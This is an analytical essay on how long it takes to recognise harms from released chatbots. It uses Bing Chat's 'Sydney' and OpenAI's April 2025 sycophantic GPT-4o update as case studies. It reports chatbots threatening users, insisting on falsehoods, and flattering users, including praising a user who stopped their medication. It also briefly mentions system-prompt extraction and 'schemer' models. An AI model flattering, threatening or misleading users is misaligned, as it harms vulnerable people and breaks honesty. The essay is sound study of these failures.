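# How long it takes to recognise the harms of released chatbots

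## What chatbot makers release and why they release it in steps

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. People use chatbots for schoolwork, computer code, medical worries, companionship and advice about their private lives. Some users have come to harm, or their families say they have. Users and journalists noticed hostile or flattering replies within days of a release, but other problems, including false beliefs that deepened over weeks of conversation, went on for months or years before a doctor, a court or the company linked them to a chatbot. The time from release to recognition is called the lag. Its length matters for how companies should release chatbots, because OpenAI has long defended releasing them in steps and learning from what goes wrong.

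The number of people who use ChatGPT each week has grown twelvefold in about three years. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ITHome, lists 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 500 million at the end of March 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. More than 100 million people now pay for the service, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These counts are OpenAI's own. With this many users, even a very rare harm can affect many people. A harm to one weekly user in a million would have affected about 100 people in November 2023 and would affect about 1,200 today.

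### Product, model and update

ChatGPT is a product, available as an app and a website, with accounts, price plans, settings and features. The model is the trained network inside the product that computes the text of each reply. An update changes the model, sometimes heavily, but the model's name usually stays the same.

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the following year it released five major updates to the model, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved a new round of training. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the GPT-4o in ChatGPT was a custom model for that product. Counting the original, at least six versions were called GPT-4o within twelve months, and a person who never changed the settings would have talked to several of them.

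In September 2026 OpenAI introduced its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and then GPT-6.1 Sol, which is one tier below it and costs a fifth as much, according to *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?* on the Albanian-language site Mesazhi. "Release" can mean the launch of a new chatbot, a new model behind an existing one, or an update to that model, so a release date is of little use unless it is clear which of these it refers to.

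A developer can change a chatbot without changing its model. It can alter the tone of every reply overnight by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It can add a memory that carries details from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI has found that memory sometimes makes flattery worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. A developer can also give the chatbot new abilities. OpenAI's dots, agents introduced in September 2026, run without waiting for a message, watch a user's email and calendar, and can pay for purchases once the user confirms, according to Mediasat.

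The way people use chatbots also changes. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that users were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. A chatbot that was fairly safe for the ways people used it one year may be less safe the next, even without a new release.

For these reasons, a search for the cause of a harm has to look beyond the model. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University studied reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems did damage. It found that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with how capable the model was, and warned that safeguards aimed at models alone could miss harms that come from the way a company builds a model into a product. The database covers AI of every kind, including simple single-purpose systems, and contains only reported cases. It is therefore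 weak evidence of the relative frequency of different chatbot harms, but better evidence that harm depends on the product as well as the model.

### How a developer tunes a model

A chatbot's model is first trained on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. After this stage, called pre-training, it can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. The developer then tunes it in a stage called post-training.

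OpenAI described two main training steps. The company first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which it scores several of the model's responses to a prompt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from a set of reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Others measure whether users like it, based partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply.

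The weight a developer gives each signal matters as much as the signal itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user shows a chatbot a poor business plan, and the developer scores answers on accuracy and user approval. A candid answer earns 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for approval, while a flattering one earns 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.58, if accuracy counts for 80 per cent of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, if the two signals count equally. A model trained with equal weights can therefore learn to flatter users even if nobody at the company wants it to.

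Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interest. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the April 2025 update, which the company withdrew within days, as "overly flattering or agreeable". The company's fuller account, published shortly afterwards, also described replies that confirmed a user's doubts, fed anger or urged impulsive acts. Users are often right, so agreement is not itself a fault. This makes sycophancy hard to catch in a single reply, because a tester has to know what the honest answer would have been.

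OpenAI's early assessment was that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped to weaken the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* suggests that this happens because reinforcement learning tends to push on whichever objective is easiest to move. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that includes such tuning.) That is a practitioner's hunch and OpenAI's account was provisional, but both agree with earlier research. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article on the episode, traces the idea of sycophantic models to 2021, when the analyst Ajeya Cotra separated models that do what their makers want from "sycophants", which tell people what they want to hear, and "schemers", which only pretend to help. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, a rival developer, found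 that tuning on human feedback did not remove sycophancy and might encourage models to keep it, and a further Anthropic study followed in 2023. Researchers had described the tendency, and a likely cause, at least two years before it made headlines.

### The case for releasing in steps

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and using the lessons from each step to make the next one safer. OpenAI explained the reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. The company defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and presented the release of weaker systems as preparation for AGI.

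One reason OpenAI gave for releasing in steps was that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. This made planning in a vacuum very difficult, it wrote, and the best course was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". TechTalks' *OpenAI's AGI strategy* (2023) explained that this means having the tools to gather feedback constantly from users and developers and updating the models regularly. OpenAI's later experience gives the point some support. After the April 2025 update, the company conceded that its tests before launch would not catch everything and that real use helped it spot subtler problems, such as changes in tone. However, the company was explaining a mistake, and its concession supports testing with a small group of volunteers about as well as it supports release to everyone.

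OpenAI also argued that a gradual transition would give people time to try the technology, governments time to write rules and economies time to adjust while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds that firsthand experience had drawn people into the debate about AI more effectively than discussion alone could have. This argument depends on the public learning from use, whether or not the company does.

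OpenAI's remaining reason for taking small steps was to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios", in which the first serious test of a very powerful system is also the last chance to correct it. The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restated this as the argument that people can prepare better for dangerous systems when progress is gradual and they have concrete AIs to think about.

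Two years later, around the beginning of March 2025, OpenAI made the practice a stated principle in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It argued that if AGI arrives in one sudden jump, today's weak systems are useful mainly for rehearsal, and developers should treat them with more caution than their power seems to warrant. As an example of this view, OpenAI cited its own decision in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, an early text generator, at first for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said it now held this second view.

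Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed OpenAI's account of its history and the lesson it drew. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, beginning with a smaller version, and The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reported his view that this was already iterative deployment, not part of a philosophy the company had since abandoned. His larger worry, according to Fortune (2025), was that the new text favoured releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Both sides agree that developers learn from public use, but they differ over what a developer must know before release.

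OpenAI has from the start attached limits to its policy of releasing models in steps. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. In 2025 it said that some future models might carry unacceptable risks, and listed narrower options: testing in secure settings, releasing only to trusted users, or releasing what an AI has made instead of the AI itself. It also cautioned that insights from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, a considerable caveat to its argument for learning from earlier models. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* states that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. All these limits concern future, more powerful systems, and none addresses a chatbot whose users gradually come to harm.

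Other developers have given similar reasons without using the phrase. Microsoft, a week after opening its Bing chatbot to testers in February 2023, wrote that it could not improve such a product in the laboratory alone. Google, announcing its chatbot Bard in the same month, said that it would combine feedback from outside users with its internal tests. OpenAI still follows the practice, but it is contested. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reported that David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports at the company, resigned in 2026 and wrote that "the time for trial and error is over". The company replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

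The argument that developers learn from releasing in steps holds only if the feedback loop is as tight as OpenAI said. With five updates in a year, each version is current for two or three months. If a harm takes longer than that to surface, the developer learns about a version that most users no longer have.

### Hazard, harm and the people who can recognise them

A hazard is a property of a system that could cause harm, whether or not it has yet. A harm is an actual injury or loss to a person. A chatbot's tendency to praise any plan, including a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medicine, is a hazard. If a user stops the medicine because of this praise and falls ill, the illness is a harm. An insulting reply that the user finds funny reveals a hazard but causes no harm.

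The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, draws almost the same line in *Name it to tame it*. It calls an event that leads to actual harm an "AI incident" and one that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard", so its hazards are events rather than properties. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. The OECD's list of harms includes injury to health, violations of rights, and damage to property and the environment. The chatbot cases that have drawn the most concern fall under health, mostly mental health, where the OECD concedes that harm is less tangible and harder to count.

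An observer recognises a harm, or a harmful behaviour, when they identify it as one the chatbot may be causing. The four kinds of observer are users and the press, the developer, clinicians and researchers, and courts and regulators.

A user can post a screenshot of a chatbot's reply within minutes, and a journalist can collect similar stories from strangers. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed in 2025 to a Rolling Stone article and a Reddit thread about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reportedly reinforced. The essay also raised the question of how often this happened, which such stories cannot answer. Users do not always know that the model has changed. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. Users who enjoy flattery also have little reason to complain about it.

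OpenAI says that before a launch it runs the model on fixed sets of test questions, has experienced staff talk to it, and checks its answers on subjects such as suicide. It also runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of people who still have the old one. After launch it monitors usage and feedback across the whole product. Only the developer knows exactly which version produced a given reply. But ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns record only what people do inside the app, and a person who grows more isolated or more deluded may rate the conversations highly and use the product more.

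Clinicians and researchers bring expert knowledge from outside the company. Clinicians see the patient, the symptoms and sometimes a worried family, which the developer does not. But they learn about the chatbot only if somebody mentions it, and one doctor may meet too few such patients to suspect a pattern. Researchers can test the chatbot directly, putting the same prompts to a model hundreds of times to measure a hazard before anyone has been hurt, as Anthropic's researchers did with sycophancy. However, they learn little from laboratory prompts about how a lonely person talks to a chatbot at night.

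Courts and regulators are usually the last to recognise a harm, since a court needs a plaintiff and a regulator needs a complaint or a report. Unlike the others, they can compel a company to hand over its records. Otherwise, they depend on the reporting channels available. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems through which companies, users, victims and others who know of an incident can report it to the institutions responsible for oversight. Those institutions can then use the reports to prevent a recurrence, discover a new risk or check whether a safeguard works. Where no such system exists, officials may learn of a harm from the news, as the public does.

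## When the clock starts and when it stops

A lag is the time between a start event, usually a release, and a stop event, usually recognition by a named observer. The figure means little unless both events are stated, because users, developers, doctors and courts rarely recognise the same harm on the same day. Depending on the events chosen, the same chatbot can have a lag of ten days or of nearly three months.

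### Where to start and stop counting

The clock can start as early as the first description of the hazard in research, which may concern another company's model and come before the product exists. The next possible start is usually the developer's first test with outside users, when the company could in principle begin to learn about the problem from real conversations. The public launch is the easiest event to date because companies announce it, but it is misleading when a later update introduces the problem. For the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, the sensible start is the release of that update, because ChatGPT was already more than two years old.

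The clock can also start at the first harm. This leaves out the time when the chatbot was risky but had not yet hurt anyone. The first harm may also have no exact date, for example when a user gradually loses touch with reality.

A complaint from a user or a relative is often the first event that can stop the clock. The first press report tells people outside the affected family about the harm. In an acknowledgement, the developer accepts that there is a problem. A change to the product is the first of these events that protects other users. An official finding, such as a judgment or a regulator's decision, tends to come last and may never come. Filing a lawsuit counts as a complaint because no court has yet made a finding.

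The right start and end points depend on the question. The time from release to the change in the product shows how long people were exposed to a hazard, while the time from the first complaint to the acknowledgement shows how well the company listens. A company looks quickest if the count starts at the latest possible event and stops at the earliest, so it has a reason to prefer that count, while a plaintiff's lawyer has a reason to prefer the longest one.

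### The four parts of a lag

The time from release to remedy has four parts. Let *r* be the date of the release, *h* the date of the first harm, *c* the date of the first report to anyone able to act on it or publish it, *a* the date of the developer's acknowledgement, and *m* the date of the change to the product. Then:

- onset time = *h* − *r*
- reporting delay = *c* − *h*
- acceptance delay = *a* − *c*
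- remedy delay = *m* − *a*

The total is their sum:

*m* − *r* = (*h* − *r*) + (*c* − *h*) + (*a* − *c*) + (*m* − *a*)

The total depends only on the release and remedy dates, because the dates in between cancel out. Two people who disagree about when a company admitted a problem will split the time differently between the acceptance delay and the remedy delay, but they will get the same total. Without the remedy delay, the sum is the time from release to the developer's recognition of the problem.

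Onset time depends on how the harm develops, the reporting delay depends on the user and those around them, and the last two parts of the total depend on the developer. A long total therefore does not by itself show that a company was slow.

Any part of this time can be zero. If the chatbot injures someone on launch day, the onset time is zero. If a journalist has a troubling conversation with the chatbot and publishes it at once, the reporting delay is almost zero.

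A part can also be negative, when events happen out of their usual order. Suppose, with invented dates, that a company releases a chatbot on 1 March. On 3 March a tester warns the company that it praises users for giving up their medicine. On 8 March a user who followed its advice falls ill. The company acknowledges the problem on 10 March and changes the chatbot on 12 March. The onset time is seven days, the reporting delay minus five, the acceptance delay seven and the remedy delay two, for a total of eleven days. The company had five days' warning before the user fell ill, but it took nine days to accept the warning and act on it. An early report prevents the first harm only if the acceptance delay and the remedy delay together are shorter than the warning period.

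Sometimes the whole lag is negative. Anthropic's studies of sycophancy in models tuned on human feedback appeared in 2022 and 2023. The earlier one preceded the ChatGPT update of April 2025 by at least two and a quarter years, and the later one by at least fifteen months.

These figures are correct but easy to misread. The researchers had recognised a tendency of models tuned in this way, but they could not have known that one particular update, not yet built, would show it strongly. If the clock stops on the day users noticed flattery in that update, the lag is positive and lasts only days. The definition of a stop event therefore has to specify whether the observer recognised a hazard of chatbots in general or the same hazard in one release. A negative lag for the general hazard does show that the developer had the means to know what to test for.

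### Bing Chat from launch to limits

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft opened it as a limited preview with a waiting list and planned to extend it to millions of people in the following weeks. GeekWire, a technology news site, dates the launch event to Tuesday 7 February. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus gives 6 February in the timeline he published two weeks later, but the weekday and the other accounts support 7 February.

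Hostile conversations appeared within days. Willison (2023) collected several in *Bing* on 15 February. In one, a Reddit user had asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, called the user unreasonable and stubborn, and asked for an apology. This conversation took place on 12 February, judging by the date the chatbot gave. In another, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had coaxed the chatbot into revealing its system prompt and its code name, Sydney, asked what it thought of him. It called him a potential threat and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

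The best-known conversation took place on the evening of 14 February, when Roose talked to Bing's chatbot for two hours and steered the conversation towards its supposed dark desires. The chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. He described the exchange in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), which The New York Times published on 16 February.

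By then Microsoft's Bing team had already published its first account of the problem, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, on the night of 15 February. The team wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It suggested that long sessions confused the model and that the model tended to mirror the user's tone. It added that most users would never run into this.

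Two days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* set a limit of five turns per session and fifty per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the limits to 17 February.

The lag from launch to limits is ten days. If the first hostile reply is treated as the first harm, the onset time is at most five days, from 7 to 12 February, because earlier hostile replies may have gone unpublished. The reporting delay and the acceptance delay together take up the next three days. The Reddit conversation was online by 15 February, but dividing the three days between the two delays would require the exact day the user posted it. The remedy delay is two days.

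### The complaint from November

On 20 February, Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic, drew attention to an old thread on Microsoft's support forum that gave the case an earlier start date. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had posted it on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT opened to the public, to complain that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney was misbehaving.

Gupta wrote that the bot "became rude" after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. In the replies Gupta posted, the chatbot answered a threat to report it by calling this a useless action and saying "You are irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quoted another reply from the thread, in which the chatbot called itself perfect and "beyond your feedback". Futurism noted another exchange in the thread, dated 5 December, in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal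 still ran Twitter and accused a user who corrected it of spreading disinformation.

The complaint came 76 days before the launch and 86 days before the limits. The main dates, on both counts, are:

| Date | Event | Days after the complaint | Days after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2022 | Gupta complains on Microsoft's forum | 0 | −76 |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches the preview | 76 | 0 |
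| 12 February | Hostile conversation later posted on Reddit | 81 | 5 |
| 15 February | The Bing team acknowledges problems of tone | 84 | 8 |
| 16 February | Roose's column appears | 85 | 9 |
| 17 February | Microsoft limits conversations | 86 | 10 |
| 20 February | Schmidt points to the November complaint | 89 | 13 |

If the clock starts at the complaint, the acceptance delay is 84 days and the remedy delay is still two days. For nearly all of the longer lag, then, a report existed but the company had not publicly accepted that there was a problem.

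The acceptance delay depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. In the post of 15 February, the Bing team admitted that the tone could go wrong but described this as rare and provoked. On 21 February Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice-president in charge of search, wrote that his team needed to work on "preventing offensive and harmful content". If his post is the first real acknowledgement, the acceptance delay grows to 90 days and the remedy delay becomes minus four days, because Microsoft had already limited conversations by then. The two delays add up to 86 days either way.

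When to stop the clock is also a matter of convention. Microsoft's limits kept users out of the long conversations in which the trouble appeared, but the model may still have had the tendency. The company soon relaxed the limits, raising the daily maximum to 60 turns and then, on 24 February, to 100, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported. Outsiders can easily date the first change to a product, but may be unable to establish when the problem was solved. Dating the start of a version is no easier, because the Bing team was issuing new releases every day.

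One release can also need a separate clock for each hazard. Microsoft's launch demonstration contained invented financial figures for the clothing company Gap, and the researcher Dmitri Brereton found them within about a week. In its post of 15 February, the Bing team promised to give the model four times as much source data for such questions. The conversation limits did nothing to resolve this other hazard, so the ten days do not apply to it.

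### Did Bing Chat harm anyone?

Roose wrote that the conversation unsettled him so deeply that he had trouble sleeping. A bad night's sleep is a real but slight effect, and he was a journalist who had set out to test the chatbot's limits and knew it was not sentient. The Reddit user who quarrelled over the date seems to have lost only time.

Gupta's case is less clear. The chatbot reportedly said that Gupta was alone and that nobody would care or help. Such replies could seriously harm a person in a crisis, but the accounts of the thread contain no sign that they harmed Gupta. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* pointed out that Gupta had grown aggressive too, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it. This may help explain the replies, since the Bing team thought that the model mirrored a user's tone. The hazard remains, because some users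 of any public chatbot will be angry.

Strictly, Bing Chat has no onset time, because there was no clear first harm. The ten days run from its launch to the fix for a hazard, so they are not comparable to the lag in a case where a user died or lost touch with reality. Bing's users could see at once that a reply was hostile, and they did not have to work out whether an illness was related to the chatbot.

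### Did anyone recognise the problem in November?

Gupta certainly recognised the harm, and said so in public. Another user in the thread wrote that the bot needed to be "removed or fixed completely" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, Semafor). So the clock for recognition by users stops on 23 November 2022.

It is harder to say when the developer recognised the harm. A customer service representative replied to the complaint that she was not quite sure she understood it and asked whether it concerned Bing, but no evidence has come out that she passed it to the engineers. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter on 19 February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team had apparently missed some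 cases.

The acceptance delay starts on the day the complaint arrived on the company's own forum, which is a public date. Outsiders cannot find out when a person with the power to change the product first saw it, and starting from then would reward a company for reading its complaints badly. One could object that a company cannot be slow to accept a report that never reached anyone in charge, but failing to pass the report on is part of the delay being measured. An 84-day acceptance delay therefore does not mean that Microsoft's executives knew for 84 days.

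Matsakis forgave them for missing a few forum posts but not for being surprised, because chatbots were known to go wrong. Microsoft's own chatbot Tay had done so in March 2016. Soon after its release on Twitter, users got it to produce racist messages, and the company took it offline in less than a day.

Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, Microsoft's supplier, had warned the company of "inaccurate or bizarre" replies before launch. If that is right, Gupta's complaint was not the only report Microsoft could have acted on. The newspaper's account is weaker evidence than a dated public post, because nobody has published the warning itself.

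The complaint bears on Microsoft's defence at the time. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", and the Bing team made the same argument in its post. They may be right about laboratories, but Gupta was using the chatbot outside one, in Microsoft's own test, eleven weeks before the launch. The test had revealed the problem, but there was no route from the forum to the people building the product.

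### Did the tests use the same model?

The 86 days measure the lag for a single system only if Gupta and Roose talked to the same one. Microsoft said at the time that Sydney was "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models". A spokesperson, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that the company had begun testing this feature in India in late 2020 and that the lessons had helped inform the new Bing. In a similar statement to Futurism, the company said only that testing had begun more than a year earlier. Neither statement identified the model that was answering users in November 2022.

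The model behind Sydney may well have changed by then. According to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* (2023), OpenAI showed Microsoft a new model in the summer of 2022, and Ribas said that demonstration inspired the new Bing. Fortune (2023) reported in March that the Bing preview had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, which means since its launch.

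Evidence that the Indian tests also used GPT-4 came out later. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, states that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety committee it shared with OpenAI. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported the same and dated the test to 2022, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests used GPT-4, but confirmed the test after the New Yorker article appeared.

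That makes it plausible, but not certain, that Gupta was talking to an early GPT-4. Neither account gives the month of the test or connects it with the complaint, and Microsoft may have run more than one model in India that year. Even if Gupta was using GPT-4, the prompt may have mattered too. Willison suspected from the leaked prompt that Microsoft had relied on a system prompt to shape the chatbot's personality, whereas OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT extensively on human feedback. If he was right, the same model might have behaved quite differently with a different prompt.

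There is also doubt about the conversation. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Fortune could not independently confirm that the replies Gupta posted were authentic, and Futurism could not verify the transcripts either. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, but when Fortune asked about Gupta's exchange, it pointed to Ribas's post instead of commenting.

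The date makes a forgery unlikely, because a hoaxer in November 2022 would have had to imitate a manner that became famous only in February 2023. The code name alone would be weaker evidence, since a reader of Marcus's newsletter found a forum thread about a Bing chatbot named Sydney from as early as 2021. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but an archived copy of Gupta's complaint survives.

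It is safest to treat the two figures as measuring different things. Microsoft limited the public Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, ten days after launch. It limited the chat feature named Sydney 86 days after the November complaint, whichever model Sydney ran on at the time. If Microsoft's records showed that Gupta had been talking to GPT-4, the 86 days would apply to that model too. If they showed an older model, Microsoft would have seen the same hazard in two successive systems, and the complaint would have been a warning about the second before most people used it.

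## Harms recognised within days

Outsiders had to piece together most of what happened with Bing Chat. OpenAI disclosed more about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It published a day-by-day account a week after the release, and reporters later interviewed people who had worked on the update.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once that the model praised them too much. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that by Saturday Altman had conceded the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and had promised a fix.

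OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it rewrote the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got it overnight and paying users got it during Tuesday. OpenAI posted a short explanation late on Tuesday and a much longer one that Friday.

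| Date (2025) | Event | Days after rollout began | Days after rollout ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Rollout begins | 0 | −1 |
| 25 April | Rollout ends | 1 | 0 |
| 26 April | Press reports Altman's concession about flattery | 2 | 1 |
| 27 April | OpenAI judges the behaviour unacceptable and changes the system prompt | 3 | 2 |
| 28 April | Rollback begins | 4 | 3 |
| 29 April | Rollback ends; first explanation | 5 | 4 |
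| 2 May | Fuller explanation | 8 | 7 |

The lag from release to remedy ranges from two days, measured from the end of the rollout to the new system prompt, to five days, measured from the first day of the rollout to the end of the rollback. OpenAI's own summary gives 25 April for the release and 28 April for the start of the rollback, a lag of three days.

Nobody has dated a first harm, so the case has no onset time. The first complaints came on 25 or 26 April, and Altman had conceded the problem by the 26th, so the acceptance delay was at most two days. Counting from the 26th, the remedy delay was one day to the new prompt and three days to the end of the rollback. If only the company's formal post of 29 April counts as an acknowledgement, the remedy delay to the new prompt is minus two days.

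These counts leave out warnings from before the release. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off. Similarly, a complaint about Bing Chat had been on Microsoft's forum for weeks before the launch. OpenAI has not published when its testers had these doubts, so it is unknown how much longer the lag would be if counted from then.

### Flattery in a single reply

Users posted screenshots of the problem. When one user presented a joke business selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat (2025). Another user posed as someone with paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity and self-trust. A third asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

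Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, collected several darker examples. A user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls got the reply "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Another user reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a divine messenger.

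Most of these examples can be seen in a single question and answer. Several users had set out to provoke the model, as Roose had done with Bing, and were in no danger from what it wrote. The screenshots showed that the updated model would endorse nearly anything, including dangerous decisions, but not how often it did so in ordinary use or whether anyone came to harm by following it.

OpenAI also gave no number of people affected, though it wrote that the behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. The Georgetown brief asked how OpenAI had told users, once it knew, that they had been receiving replies of this kind. The company, the press and the public thus recognised a hazard within days. The delusions that some GPT-4o users developed over weeks of conversation came to light much more slowly, and not only in connection with this update.

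### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI usually updated GPT-4o by testing many small training adjustments separately and then combining the promising ones into a single model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may each have contributed to sycophancy once combined.

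Two training changes that are harmless separately can make a model flatter users when combined. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model stays candid as long as the main reward signal carries more than 60 per cent of the total weight in training, and that the signal starts at 80 per cent. If each change takes away 12 points, either one alone leaves 68 per cent, and the model still behaves well. Both together leave 56 per cent, and flattery takes over. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

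One of the changes in the update was a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared not to have trained on these ratings in this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They reported that teams who examined the update on the Monday also found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

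The system prompt may have added to the flattery. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback, and according to Fortune (2025) the earlier one told the model to "match the user's vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's long account mentions the prompt only as part of the remedy. The company has since written that changing a prompt affects a model's replies less than changing its training does, so the wording probably explains at most part of the flattery.

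In the checks before release, the finished model's results on the fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that research part of the release process. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too, and it is hard to explain the omission by the problem being new.

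Safety evaluations could block a launch, but apart from questions about suicide and health, they dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. A model that told well-meaning users what they wanted to hear fell outside that main category. OpenAI measured other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, mainly to track its progress. It used red teaming, in which hired or internal testers try to break a model, for its most advanced models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be subtle.

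In both accounts, staff noticed something before the public did, but the accounts differ on the "vibe check", OpenAI's name for having experienced staff talk to the model. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style, and that some said the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described a sharper warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters relied largely on unnamed sources, while OpenAI had an interest in presenting the warning as vague.

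The last check was the A/B test. Among the few candidates that reached this stage, users preferred the replies of a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. But a flattering model can be expected to do well on these measures, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn users' approval, which the A/B test then measured. The test could not show whether users liked the new version because it was better or because it flattered them. OpenAI later wrote that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to reveal the problem.

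OpenAI then had to choose between good scores and the doubts of a few experts, and it released the model, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the human testers. The Georgetown brief also mentions departures from OpenAI's safety teams in 2024 and a Financial Times report, two weeks before the update, that the company had greatly reduced the time and resources for safety testing. These may have mattered, but the brief does not connect either to the decision about HH. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to test for sycophancy, or if OpenAI had given the testers' doubts more weight.

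### What OpenAI changed afterwards

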